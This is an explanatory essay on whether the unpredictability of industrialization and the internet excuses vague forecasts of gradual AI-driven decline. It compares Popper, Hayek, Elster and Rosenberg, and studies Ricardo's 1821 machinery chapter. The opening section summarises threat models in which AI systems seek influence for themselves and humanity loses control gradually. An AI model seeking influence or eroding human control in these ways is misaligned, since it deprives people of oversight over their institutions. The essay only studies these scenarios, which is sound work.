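# Does the unpredictability of past transformations excuse vague forecasts of AI-driven decline?

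## The vagueness objection and the reply from history

Accounts of slow AI-driven decline hold that people could lose control over their economies and governments gradually, without a coup or a sudden machine takeover. Companies, public agencies and voters hand tasks to AI systems one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until nobody can take them back. *What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) is a much-discussed example. It describes a society that gets better and better at optimizing proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as reported crime in place of actual crime. Over time the proxies diverge from what people want, and there may be no single moment at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. (The second half of the post adds a faster ending, in which AI systems that seek influence for themselves cause a breakdown.) Such accounts are structural,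 meaning that they explain an outcome by incentives, competition or dependence among many actors rather than by one actor's plan.

Christiano's post appeared on LessWrong, an online forum. When the forum's users later reviewed the posts of 2019, the AI researcher Rohin Shah nominated it. He agreed with other commenters that it was "light on concrete details", but found even its abstract stories more compelling than the usual descriptions of the future. Richard Ngo, also an AI researcher, reread the post to quote its examples and found it "all very vague". It described automated systems failing one after another, but he could not tell what those systems would be doing or which shocks a society could recover from. He also asked whether the AI systems would need control of the military or basic infrastructure, and how well they would have to cooperate with each other. Because the post left these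 questions open, he came to think the scenario less likely.

Ngo's complaint generalises into the vagueness objection, which is that an account of slow AI-driven decline is too vague for any observation to count against it. No observation can support such an account either. Christiano expects people to grow richer for a while. If a defender of his story would also count falling incomes as a sign of decline, then income figures cannot help anyone decide whether the story is true. Tobias Baumann, another commenter, raised a related worry. He called these problems "perennial issues" that might get better or worse with advanced AI, since organisations have always pursued what they can easily measure. On that view, an official who manipulates the crime figures next year is weak evidence of AI-driven decline at best, because officials did the same long before machine learning.

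Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* states the demand more precisely, though about a different kind of story. It is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn of catastrophe from superintelligent AI. Mechanize is an AI company with a commercial interest in the answer, but its standard is reasonable. Mechanize asks for testable predictions about earlier systems, and calls a theory that has none "functionally unfalsifiable". It grants that asking for direct evidence of an unfriendly superintelligence that already exists would be too much. The vagueness objection is best read similarly, as a demand for predictions that can be checked before the outcome arrives, not for a forecast of the final state of the world.

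### The reply in numbered form

Defenders of slow-decline stories have an answer available. Who in 1780 could have described the factory inspectorate or the railway suburb? Who in 1985 could have described what the web would do to political campaigning? Set out in steps, the reply from history goes like this:

1. Industrialization and the internet reshaped institutions, and some groups lost power or income in the process.
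2. Nobody could have described those changes in detail before they happened.
3. A person who had warned of them in general terms would still have been right, and contemporaries would have made a mistake if they had dismissed the warning for its lack of detail.
4. AI may bring a transformation of the same kind.

Conclusion: it is a mistake to dismiss an account of slow AI-driven decline for its lack of detail.

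The numbered argument is a reconstruction. Several people have published parts of it, but no one appears to have published the whole argument in defence of a slow-decline story.

Christiano himself comes closest to excusing the missing detail, though he doesn't appeal to history. Near the end of *What failure looks like*, he writes that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". His reasoning is presumably that each added detail makes a story less probable. If a story has five independent details, each with a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 3%, even if the general outcome is very likely. But he still names a cause and a condition. He goes on to say that if powerful machine learning routinely produces influence-seeking systems, and people cannot select against them, things will probably go badly.

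David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, does bring in industrialization. He co-wrote the paper "Gradual disempowerment", which argues that humanity could lose control over its future even if AI systems faithfully follow their operators' instructions. In a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity with a podcast, he pointed to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but they still mostly missed out on the new wealth. He uses them as a precedent for the direction of change, to show that a group can have every advantage and still lose, and not to excuse missing detail. He does say that the subject is "very fuzzy", and so far off that any particular scenario sounds a bit far-fetched. But he treats the vagueness as a problem to fix.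 He grants that claims such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" are very vague, and he counts making them measurable among the most basic work still to do. One of his co-authors is helping to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index for this purpose.

*If AI is normal technology history is not reassuring* uses history differently, taking from past upheavals a base rate for how long the harm lasts: roughly 10,000 years of misery after the adoption of agriculture and closer to 100 after industrialization. The essay acknowledges that the sample is tiny. It also questions the reference class, that is, whether to compare AI with earlier technological revolutions or with the emergence of a new and smarter species. That doubt also weakens the reply from history, because if AI resembles the arrival of a new species, what people could or could not foresee in 1780 has little bearing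 on what they can foresee now.

### What a forecast may specify

Much depends on what "detail" means. Suppose a council plans a bypass around a market town, and a resident forecasts trouble for the shops in the centre. She could give any of four kinds of detail.

She could predict details, such as the bakery closing in the second spring after the road opens, the shoe shop closing a year later, and a supermarket going up beside the new roundabout. She could predict only a direction, that trade in the centre will fall. She could state a mechanism, meaning a chain of causes leading from a condition to an effect. Drivers who now stop on impulse and buy something will take the bypass instead, so the shops will lose their custom and those with thin margins will close. She could also state the conditions under which the mechanism operates, which are that passing drivers make up a good share of the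 customers and that residents don't start coming into the centre more often once the lorries have gone.

The conditions can matter more than anything else on her list. Say the shops serve 500 customers a day, 100 of whom are passing drivers, and the bypass removes 60% of the through traffic. If stops fall in proportion, the shops lose 60 customers a day, or 12% of their trade. In a town where only 10 of the 500 are passing drivers, the same mechanism makes the shops lose 6 customers a day, a little over 1%, and the shopkeepers would probably never notice. A forecaster who leaves out the conditions can't tell the council which of these losses to expect.

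Her mechanism is also checkable, meaning she has stated it clearly enough that evidence available before the final outcome could count against it. If she is right, the café and the petrol station, which depend on drivers, should lose business well before the hairdresser does. A traffic count and a few months of till receipts are enough to test this. If through traffic drops by 60% and the café's takings hold up, she has the mechanism wrong, and everyone can know it years before the fate of the town centre is clear.

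A neighbour who forecasts only that the bypass will be bad for the centre can still maintain, after ten good years, that the decline is on its way. If the shops close in the eleventh year because their customers have started to buy online, he will claim success, and he will be right about the direction, even though the bypass did not cause the closures.

Whether a missing or mistaken detail is a fault depends partly on who needs the forecast and for what. If the resident is wrong about the bakery and the butcher closes first, the error hardly matters to the council, which is deciding whether to build, but it matters a great deal to the baker, who sold the business on the resident's advice.

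### The weak and the strong version

The reply from history contains two arguments. They sound like one because "detail" sometimes means the bakery's closing date and sometimes means the whole chain of causes.

Under the weak version, a forecast can leave out dates, actors, products and the order of events, but it must still give a mechanism that can be checked. This allows what the economist Friedrich Hayek called pattern prediction, which forecasts the general kind of outcome but not the particular events. Under the strong version, a forecast can leave out the mechanism too and give only a general direction of decline. The resident with her traffic counts meets the weak version's standard, but her neighbour's forecast is acceptable only under the strong version.

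The weak version requires only that nobody before industrialization or the internet could have supplied the dates and names, which hardly anyone would dispute. The strong version also requires that nobody could have stated the mechanism in a checkable form. This is a much riskier claim about the past, because it fails if even one writer described the mechanism in print beforehand, clearly enough for contemporaries to test. A defender can retreat from "nobody could" to "hardly anybody did", but if some forecasters managed to state a mechanism, a reader may fairly ask why this forecaster has not.

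Even if the extra premise is true and nobody could have known the mechanism, that only excuses forecasters for leaving it out, and it does not follow that readers should have believed them. To show that they should have, the defender would need evidence that forecasts giving only a direction have tended to come true, and the reply offers none. The weak version avoids this difficulty because it relies on the mechanism, and whatever evidence bears on it, to persuade readers.

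An optimist could also use the strong version. She could forecast that AI will slowly strengthen self-government, offer no mechanism, and point out that nobody in 1780 could have explained in advance how industrialization would raise living standards. She and the pessimist would have the same excuse, but they can't both be right about the direction, so we need something else to decide between them. The obvious candidate is a mechanism that one of them can state and the other can try to refute.

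### Four questions for past forecasts

Since the strong version rests on a claim about what people in the past could have stated, anyone can test it against forecasts that people in the past did make. Four questions do most of the work:

1. What did the forecaster specify, out of details, direction, mechanism and conditions?
2. What could have counted against the forecast before the final outcome?
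3. What happened?
4. Did the missing detail matter?

The author's original text has to show what could have counted against a forecast, because later admirers readily supply a test that the author left out. When checking what happened, it helps to separate the outcome from the mechanism. In the case of the neighbour's closed shops, the forecast had the right direction but the wrong mechanism. The opposite also occurs. The bypass may drain the passing trade just as the resident expected while a new housing estate fills the shops again, so the forecast fails even though its mechanism was sound. Whether the missing detail mattered depends on who is using the forecast, as the different answers from the council and the baker show.

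Historical cases can mislead because the forecasts people remember are disproportionately the successful ones. Editors reprint the pamphlet that proved right and neglect the many others that predicted ruin or glory from the same invention. Duvenaud described a related problem to 80,000 Hours. He and several colleagues are training language models only on text from before a cut-off such as 1930, to see how well the models can predict what came later. Most of the questions anyone thinks to ask the models concern things that happened, so the question itself is a clue to the answer. He gives the example of a visitor from the future asking whether he is worried about Lithuania invading Canada, which would give him a reason to worry that he didn't have before.

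The bias affects some conclusions more than others. One remembered success refutes the claim that nobody could have stated a mechanism in advance, even if the forecaster was unusual. But it does not show how often forecasters with a clear mechanism were right. Finding that out would require counting the failures too, including those that were never reprinted.

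## Why the details of social change resist prediction, and what can be predicted without them

Philosophers and economists have given reasons why nobody could have described industrialization or the internet in detail beforehand. Their reasons matter for choosing between the weak and strong versions of the reply from history, because they show whether only dates, names and products are unpredictable or the mechanism is too.

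### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against thinkers, Marxists among them, who hoped to find laws of historical development and predict the future from them. He called them historicists. In the preface he gives his argument in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge has a strong influence on the course of history.
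2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, meaning a social science of historical development that would correspond to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicists are attempting something impossible.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. If someone could work out today what scientists will discover in twenty years, we would already have the discovery. Popper adds that this holds for any predictor, even a calculating machine, because it can't have the results of its calculations before it has done them. He thought his earlier arguments had shown only that historicism was a poor method. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the book, he regarded this one as a refutation "for strictly logical reasons".

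Step 3 is too strong if it means that nobody can predict anything about a society's future. Knowledge may strongly influence history without being the only influence. A town can forecast fairly well how many eleven-year-olds its schools will have in ten years, because most of those children are already alive and no discovery in physics is likely to change the number much. Step 2 also concerns only the content of discoveries, so a forecaster can safely predict that chemists will keep finding new compounds, but not which ones.

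Directly after the five steps in the preface, Popper says that his argument refutes historical prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence the development in question. People can still test social theories, he says, by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. Section 20 of the book gives examples, phrased as things that nobody can do. One is that a government cannot introduce agricultural tariffs and at the same time reduce the cost of living. Rewritten as a conditional prediction, this becomes "if the government taxes imported food, the cost of living will not fall". A statistician could check that within a year or two. A new fertiliser might spoil the test by making food cheaper in the meantime, so the forecast also needs the condition that farming methods stay roughly as they are. With that condition, the forecaster does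 not need to know what agronomists will discover.

Popper rules out unconditional forecasts of developments that depend on future discoveries. This would excuse a forecaster in 1780 for leaving out the telegraph, but not for failing to say what would happen to hand weavers if somebody built a steam-powered loom. Popper's argument therefore supports the weak version. His view that a scientific theory must exclude some possible observations supports it even more strongly.

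Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish-born moral philosopher, illustrated Popper's idea with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). A man in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. The first man describes the rim, spokes and hub, then realises that his prediction can't come true because he has just invented the wheel himself.

To predict an invention, a forecaster has to say what people will invent. Describing something radically new takes a concept that nobody has had before, and finding that concept is a large part of inventing the thing. A forecaster therefore cannot fully describe a radically new invention before someone invents it.

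The argument is sound, but it covers less than it may seem to. The man in the story could still have predicted that somebody would find a way for two people to move a load that took ten at the time, without knowing what the invention would be. The argument also doesn't apply to things that people imagined long before they could build them, such as flying machines. And once the first cart exists, anyone can ask how carts will affect porters.

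In both cases that the reply from history relies on, the technology was already in use. By 1780 steam engines had been pumping water out of British mines for decades, and by 1985 researchers were emailing each other over computer networks. A forecaster did not have to invent either technology. On MacIntyre's argument, she can be excused only for not describing later inventions, such as the locomotive and the web browser.

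MacIntyre had further reasons for doubting social prediction. People in a contest try to predict their opponents while staying unpredictable themselves, and small accidents can decide large events. He also thought that the generalisations of social science hold only for the most part, so one counterexample does not refute them. A single café that thrives after a bypass opens would not refute the market-town resident's mechanism, but several cafés in several towns would. In the same chapter, though, he lists things that people can predict, including some causal regularities in social life, such as the effect of social class on educational opportunity in Britain and Germany. Anyone who can state a regularity like that is close to having a checkable mechanism.

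### Why people misjudged the radio and the laser

The economist Nathan Rosenberg argues in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) that people have failed to anticipate the impact of successful innovations "even after their technical feasibility has been established".

One of his examples is the radio. Its inventor, Guglielmo Marconi, expected his customers to be steamship companies, newspapers and navies, which needed to send private messages between points where nobody could string a wire. He did not think of broadcasting. A man who later became a leader of that industry could think of only one regular use for broadcasting, the Sunday sermon, because that was the only time one person regularly addressed a mass public.

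The laser is another example. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research arm, at first refused to apply for a patent on it. According to Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the laser, they reasoned that light waves had never been important to communications, so the invention had little bearing on the company's business. In 1966 the best transatlantic telephone cable could carry 138 conversations at once. The first fibre-optic cable, which sends laser light through glass, could carry 40,000 in 1988, and the new cables of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million.

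Marconi mistakenly thought of radio as a supplement to the existing wire network, useful where wires could not go. Early railway builders made the same kind of mistake when they planned lines to feed the canals. To see what the laser was worth, the lawyers would have had to foresee much better optical fibre as well, because the fibre of the early 1960s could not carry telephone traffic. Rosenberg prefers the word "ignorance" to "uncertainty" for such situations, because people lack even a rough idea of how probable the various outcomes are. He argues that people cannot work out a technology's social effects by looking at the hardware. In 1994 he applied this to the internet, saying that people who believed they knew how the "information highway" would shape the future should review a little history, according to Stanford University News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology,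 economist says*.

The strong version has some support here. Suppose somebody in 1905 wanted to forecast how radio would affect elections. The most important step in the causal chain is that a politician can speak to millions of voters in their homes, and a forecaster who shared Marconi's idea of radio could not have included it. She is missing only a use of the technology, but without it she has no mechanism by which radio would change elections.

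How far this helps the strong version depends on whether everyone shared Marconi's idea, and Rosenberg gives a counterexample. David Sarnoff, who later led the Radio Corporation of America, had a "lively vision" of radio bringing news and music into every household. Rosenberg cites a biography from 1985, when everyone knew how radio had turned out, so a dated memo by Sarnoff would be better evidence. Somebody could also have made a conditional prediction about the laser. The spectrum of light is about a thousand times wider than the radio spectrum, so if engineers found a way to send light over long distances without losing much of it, a single cable would carry far more calls. The lawyers' explanation, at least as Townes remembered it, was only about what light had done for telephones in the past.

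Rosenberg calls his discussion "anecdotal" and says he selected the anecdotes to include many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century. So they show that people misjudged important technologies, but not how often. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who commented on the paper, adds some cases in which people overestimated technological change. He writes that half a century earlier, people expected space travel to be common by the 1990s, and many feared total control by a central government with incredible technologies.

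Mokyr also extends the argument from technology to institutions, which are the subject of the reply from history. He argues that technology, science and institutions each develop unpredictably and influence one another, so it would be "foolhardy" to build models that predict which institutions will emerge. He does allow negative conditional predictions, such as that if a mutation produced a 300-pound insect, it would not survive. But he holds that narrowing the range of the possible "does not amount to prediction", which seems too strict. The council with the bypass would want to know that the café can't keep its present takings if most of the through traffic goes, even if nobody could say what would replace it.

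Despite these examples, Rosenberg makes a forecast of his own. In 1910, he reports, 25% of American factories used electric power, and twenty years later 75% did. Significant productivity gains did not appear until the 1920s, about forty years after the first dynamos, because a factory usually needed a complete redesign to make good use of electricity and owners did not want to discard plants that still worked. The early adopters were mainly new industries building their first factories. Rosenberg thought that computers might follow a similar course, with their great economic benefits still to come, and American productivity growth did speed up for about a decade from the mid-1990s. He named no products and gave no firm date, but the mechanism he described implies that firms starting from scratch should make good use of computers before firms that have to reorganise, which anyone could have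 checked early on.

### Predicting the pattern

Hayek called a forecast like this a pattern prediction. He developed the idea in "The Theory of Complex Phenomena", a 1964 essay in a volume honouring Popper, and returned to it when he received the Nobel Prize in economics.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek explains why economists cannot predict particular prices or wages. A physicist can study a gas using averages over its molecules, but averages are not enough for a market, where the outcome also depends on who knows what and who trades with whom. To predict particular events, an economist would need the relevant facts about every participant, and those facts are scattered among millions of people. Without them, she can predict only "some of the general attributes of the structures that will form themselves".

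He illustrates this with a ball game between players of roughly equal skill. If we knew the state of each player's attention, perceptions and muscles at every moment, we could probably predict the result, but we can't know these things and so can't predict it. But someone who knows the rules of various games can soon tell which one they are playing, and then knows what kinds of action to expect. She is wrong if she decides that it is football and the players keep picking up the ball and running with it.

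Hayek insists that pattern predictions can be refuted in the same way, even though they are less specific than predictions in physics. His main example in the 1964 essay is the theory of evolution, which can't predict which species will appear next but does rule out a great deal. It would count against the theory if horses began to give birth to foals with wings, or if breeders cut a hind paw off every dog for generations and puppies then started to be born without that paw. Hayek acknowledges that theories of complex phenomena will be harder to refute than theories of simple ones, but he thinks we have to accept this if we want to study complex phenomena at all.

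Hayek's example in the lecture is unemployment. He thinks its chief cause is a mismatch between what people want to buy and where labour and other resources are employed. The mismatch persists because something, usually monopolies or governments, has distorted prices and wages. He can describe each step, but he admits he cannot say which wages would remove the mismatch. He also says he would be proved wrong if wages rose generally, with a constant money supply, and this did not lead to unemployment.

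That is more than many forecasters offer, but the test is difficult to run because central banks rarely hold the money supply constant. Hayek also made a forecast in the lecture that was later tested. He argued that governments were creating jobs that could last only as long as the money supply kept growing at the same or an accelerating rate, and that substantial unemployment would return as soon as inflation stopped accelerating. In the early 1980s central banks brought inflation down, and American unemployment rose to nearly 11%. This refutable pattern prediction was right, but it is weak evidence for his mechanism, because the economists he was arguing against also expected unemployment to rise when spending fell. Telling the two theories apart would require knowing whether the losses were concentrated in the jobs that the earlier monetary expansion had created, and Hayek did not identify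 those jobs in the lecture.

Hayek supports the weak version. The economist Tyler Cowen has appealed to both him and Popper in the AI debate. To use Hayek's excuse, a forecaster must have a theory and lack the data to fill it in; a sense that things will get worse is not enough. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's method, points out that the theory may be incomplete too, in which case even complete data would not yield a full explanation. Every gap in a theory widens the range of outcomes it allows, so this gives limited support to the strong version, though a defender might take it to suggest that gaps in the mechanism are normal. The resident in the bypass example could leave out how shopkeepers will respond to losing customers and still predict that the café will lose customers first. If she also leaves out why drivers stop in the town, her theory no longer excludes any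 outcome, and Hayek's claim that such predictions can be refuted no longer applies.

### Explaining afterwards

The social theorist Jon Elster takes a view that fits the strong version much better in *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007). He calls a stated chain of causes, such as the resident's account of drivers and shops, a "causal chain". He reserves the word "mechanism" for common and recognisable causal patterns that either start to operate under conditions we mostly don't know or have consequences we can't determine. Mechanisms, he writes, "allow us to explain, but not to predict."

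Some children of alcoholics become alcoholics themselves, and others never drink. People sometimes copy their parents and sometimes rebel against them, and nobody can tell in advance which a given child will do. If the child grows up to be a teetotaller, we may suspect that we know why. Elster claims only that we don't know what decides the outcome, not that it is random in itself.

In other cases both patterns occur at once and have opposite effects. His example is a tyrant who starts to oppress his subjects more. Harsher punishment makes them more afraid, which discourages resistance, but it also makes them hate him more, which encourages it.

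A small difference can reverse the result, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 200 people in an occupied town hate the occupiers enough to resist, but fear holds back half of them, leaving 100 active resisters. The occupiers begin shooting hostages, and the number who hate them enough to resist rises to 400. If fear now holds back 70% of them, there are 120 resisters and the policy has backfired. If fear holds back 80%, there are 80 resisters and it has worked. An analyst who understood both fear and hatred well, but could only estimate the share held back as between 70% and 80%, could not say whether resistance would grow or shrink.

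At exactly 75% there are still 100 resisters. An observer who counted only resisters would conclude that the shootings had no effect, although twice as many people now hate the occupiers enough to fight them. Elster makes the same point about television violence, where weak overall effects could hide strong, opposite effects on different groups of viewers.

His example of tyranny is a real one. During the Second World War, resistance members in German-occupied countries sometimes killed German soldiers to provoke reprisals, assuming that hatred would outweigh fear. This did not always work as they hoped. In three Italian villages where the Germans carried out savage reprisals in 1944, part of the villagers' strong and lasting hatred was directed at the partisans. Fifty years later, some villagers were still hostile to them because they held them responsible for the massacres.

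Elster's argument is very helpful to a defender of the strong version. Popper and Hayek both expect a forecaster to say in advance what would follow under stated conditions, but Elster gives a reason why even a good social scientist often can't. She may know all the patterns involved without knowing which will operate or which will have the strongest effect, so a social change can be fully explicable afterwards even if it was unpredictable beforehand. On this view, historians' ability to explain how industrialization changed the family or the town does not mean that anyone in 1780 should have predicted those changes.

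Explanations given afterwards may be less secure than this suggests. In *The Best Swimmers Drown*, the philosopher Johannes Persson objects that a good explanation should still hold when someone adds causal detail without revising what was already there, and that Elster's explanations seem not to. For example, a historian might explain an uprising by the hatred that followed a round of reprisals. A colleague might then discover that fear had risen even more, and that people rose up because an ally had landed weapons nearby. The historian would still be right about the hatred, but it would no longer explain the uprising.

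### Whether Elster leaves any forecast standing

A bigger problem with resting the strong version on Elster is that it predicts a direction without a mechanism, whereas Elster identifies mechanisms but can't predict the direction when they come in opposing pairs. A forecaster who says she can't be expected to give a mechanism, because social mechanisms don't allow prediction, has also given up her reason for predicting decline rather than improvement. Likewise, the occupiers' analyst can't conclude that resistance will grow merely because nobody can prove that it will shrink.

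Elster still allows for some forecasts. Sometimes researchers discover what triggers a mechanism, and then, as Elster puts it, a law replaces the mechanism, though usually a weak law. He describes an experiment on how people feel about things they can't have, which may seem worthless (the grapes are sour) or more desirable (forbidden fruit tastes best). The experimenters asked people to rank four records. They told one group that each person would receive a randomly chosen record the next day, and told another that each person could choose one. The next day they told both groups that the record each person had ranked third was unavailable, and asked them to rank all four again. People who had expected a random record now thought less of the missing one, while people who had expected to choose thought more of it. A control group, which heard nothing about a missing record, did not change its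 ranking. The experimenters had taken a choice away from only one group, and someone who knows this can predict the direction of the change, which no one could do from the two proverbs alone.

The analyst in the occupied town can do something similar. She can state the deciding condition, which is that the shootings will backfire if fear holds back less than three quarters of those who hate the occupiers enough to resist. She can also test the two effects separately. People in a neighbouring district who hear about the shootings but have no reason to expect any of their own should show the hatred without much of the fear. If they are indifferent, half of her theory is wrong, and she will know this before she learns whether there is an uprising. Popper allowed conditional predictions of this kind, which do not require a forecast of the final result.

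Elster describes one kind of forecast that gives a direction without identifying a mechanism. When the price of a good goes up, people buy less of it. Economists can predict this without knowing whether buyers are calculating, following habit or acting at random, because all three mechanisms lead to the same result when buyers can afford less of the good. Even this law has exceptions. Some buyers want a luxury because it is expensive, and poor families may buy less bread when it gets cheaper because they can then afford some meat.

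This is probably the best model for a forecaster who wants to predict decline without specifying the mechanism. She would need a constraint that plays the same role as the buyer's limited budget and pushes towards decline whatever the people involved want or believe. If she can name it, others can look for cases in which the constraint holds but decline does not follow. She will then have met the weak version's requirement and will no longer need the strong one.

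## Ricardo's 1821 forecast about machinery and workers

The strong version fails if even one writer described beforehand, in a form that contemporaries could check, how a transformation would hurt people. For industrialization, the best candidate is David Ricardo, a wealthy stockbroker who became one of the founders of modern economics and, in 1819, a Member of Parliament. In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In it he argued that machines could make workers poorer and worked through an example in pounds.

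### How Ricardo changed his mind

For years he had believed the opposite. He reasoned that if new machines let a stocking factory produce four times as many stockings with the same workers, but customers wanted only twice as many, the owner would discharge some workers. The owner would still have the capital that used to pay them, and to earn a return on it he would hire them, or others, to make something else. Wages would stay the same, goods would get cheaper, and workers would gain along with everyone else.

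Ricardo defended this view until shortly before he gave it up. Piero Sraffa traces the change in his introduction to the book, which Liberty Fund has put online as *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy*. In 1817 John Barton argued in a pamphlet that machinery could harm workers, but he did not persuade Ricardo. In 1819 Ricardo told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. When his follower J. R. McCulloch endorsed Barton's ideas in January 1820, Ricardo wrote to correct him. McCulloch accepted the correction, and in March 1821 he published an article claiming that no improvement in machinery could possibly reduce the demand for labour. By then Ricardo had changed his mind, and McCulloch complained bitterly when he saw the new edition.

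The economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think events probably changed Ricardo's mind. He sat on a parliamentary committee on the poor laws while handloom weavers, who wove cloth at home, were protesting about their falling pay. They concede that nobody has found a decisive moment. MIT's Stone Center (2026) is less careful in a later summary, stating as fact that he changed his mind after witnessing the weavers' collapse. Sraffa's evidence suggests that argument was the more likely cause. In the autumn of 1820, in notes on a book by Thomas Malthus, Ricardo asked what would happen to workers if horses did nearly all their work. An acquaintance also recorded that his own objection, raised over dinner, led Ricardo to reconsider.

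Ricardo's chapter doesn't discuss the weavers, and it mentions a cotton manufacturer only as another employer to whom the same reasoning would apply. This suggests that he wasn't mainly describing what he saw happening to the weavers. If he was, he deserves less credit as a forecaster.

### The £20,000 example

Ricardo imagines a capitalist who both farms and manufactures necessities, with a capital of £20,000. Of this, £7,000 is fixed capital in buildings and tools. The other £13,000 is circulating capital, a stock of food and other necessities that supports his workers for a year. He pays them £13,000 in wages, which they spend on his goods. Over the year they produce new goods worth £15,000. He sets aside £13,000 of this to support them next year and consumes the remaining £2,000, a 10% profit on his capital.

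The following year he has half his workers build a machine while the other half produce food and necessities as usual. He still pays £13,000 in wages. At the end of the year he owns a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. Together with his old buildings and tools, that makes £22,000, which is his original capital plus the usual £2,000 profit. But once he has consumed the profit, he has only £5,500 of goods left to support workers.

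| | Before the machine | While workers build it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The fund that employs labour has shrunk by £7,500, or about 58%, to £5,500. The machine and the smaller workforce now need to produce only £7,500 of goods a year, enough to replace that £5,500 and leave £2,000 in profit. Ricardo calls the whole output the gross produce and the owner's part of it the net produce. The gross produce has halved, but the owner has no reason to mind because the net produce is the same.

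The capitalist in Ricardo's example has no obvious reason to build the machine, since he earns £2,000 with or without it. Ricardo seems to answer that the £2,000 will buy more once machines have made goods cheaper, and that whoever first uses a machine makes large profits for a while.

The effect on workers depends on how wages respond. Suppose the original £13,000 supported 500 people at £26 a year each. At the same wage, £5,500 supports about 211 of them and the rest lose their jobs. If all 500 compete for the work and nobody else is hiring, £5,500 could support everyone at £11 each. In Ricardo's example, people lose their jobs. But elsewhere in the chapter he says that when a war ends, the men it employed compete for jobs and push wages down, so his reasoning allows for both results.

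### The conditions and the offsets

In Ricardo's account, an employer turns part of his wage fund into a machine, which keeps up his profit on a smaller output, and he then needs fewer workers. Ricardo claims only that this can happen, and only if the employer pays for the machine out of the wage fund and the gross produce falls. If the machine raises output enough to keep the gross produce from falling, Ricardo expects every class to gain, including workers.

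Ricardo also described what would soften the harm. Cheaper goods would let the owner live as well as before on less money and save the difference, and the new savings would employ new workers. He thought these savings "must soon" create a larger fund than the one the workers had lost. He admitted that he had made the machine arrive suddenly to keep the example simple. Inventions really come gradually, he said, and employers mostly pay for them with new savings, so the demand for labour keeps growing, but more slowly than capital does. He opposed discouraging machinery because owners would then take their capital abroad, where it would employ no British workers.

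So Ricardo specified a direction, a mechanism and its conditions, and left out the dates, the trades and the machines.

Contemporaries could have checked this forecast within a few years. In the sudden case, an employer who installs a machine should pay less in wages and produce less, without losing profit. Ricardo gives the example of a clothier, who would make less cloth than before. In the gradual case, spending on wages should grow more slowly than total capital. The account books of a few dozen mills would have largely settled both points.

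One exception makes Ricardo's account harder to refute. He says that a farmer who replaces fifty men with horses may produce more than before and still leave the men worse off, because the food that supported them now feeds the horses. A defender could cite this case whenever output failed to drop, but would still have to show that owners were now spending on fodder, or on coal for a steam engine, what they had once spent on wages.

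### What happened to the weavers

The cotton industry introduced two kinds of machine in succession, with different results. The first mechanized spinning. Acemoglu and Johnson report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours in the early 1700s and only 300 by about 1795. Many spinners lost their work, but the cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, and thousands of the displaced spinners took up the handloom. The years from about 1780 to 1800 were the weavers' golden age.

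When the power loom arrived, no neighbouring trade was short of workers in the same way. A handloom weaver earned about 240 pence a week in 1806 and 99 in 1820, while the pay of cotton factory workers stayed near 120. Consumer prices did not fall to offset this, so the weavers' real wages fell by more than half. Even so, the number of weavers rose from 184,000 to 240,000 over the same years, and the country had no mass unemployment. The trade shrank only later, to 53,000 weavers in 1847 and 3,000 in 1862.

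Multiplying the number of workers by their wages gives a rough weekly wage bill for the whole cotton industry, including factories. It fell 28%, from about £229,000 in 1806 to £164,000 in 1820. This fall fits Ricardo's example, but in his example output falls too, whereas the output of cotton cloth grew enormously. Britain's raw cotton imports rose from about 26 million lb a year in the early 1790s to 300 million lb in the early 1830s.

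The timing also makes it harder to blame machinery for the fall in weavers' pay. Piece rates for weaving muslin at Bolton were already falling after 1800, when hardly anyone used a power loom. Near Colne, another Lancashire town, a weaving family could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only about 27 in 1816. In 1817, factories still employed only about 10,000 weavers, compared with 228,000 at handlooms. As Ricardo's remark about the end of a war suggests, the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 may explain part of this drop in earnings. Weaving was also cheap to take up and easy to learn, so newcomers could keep crowding in.

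Acemoglu and Johnson agree with Ricardo that machines can hurt workers, but they rely on a different mechanism. Employers hire based on what one more worker would add, and a machine can reduce that amount while raising average output per worker. Workers then lose unless other industries hire them or the new technology creates new tasks for people. They also need some power to claim a share of the gains, and in Britain then, fewer than one man in ten could vote and the law did not let workers bargain collectively. Their account does not require output to fall, and it explains the difference between spinning and weaving, which Ricardo's example does not.

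### Engels' pause

The best-known figures for the whole country, rather than for weavers alone, come from *Engels' pause* (2009) by the economic historian Robert Allen, who named the period after Friedrich Engels's description of English workers in the 1840s. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but the average real wage (what wages could buy) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen took the output figures for the earlier period from estimates by Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, and the wages from Charles Feinstein. He also found that profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40% in the middle of the nineteenth.

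The direction is roughly what Ricardo warned of, although average wages stagnated and did not collapse. But his warning applied to a fall in the country's gross produce, which was certainly not falling, since output per worker rose by 46% and the population grew. Ricardo had said that all classes would gain if gross produce did not fall.

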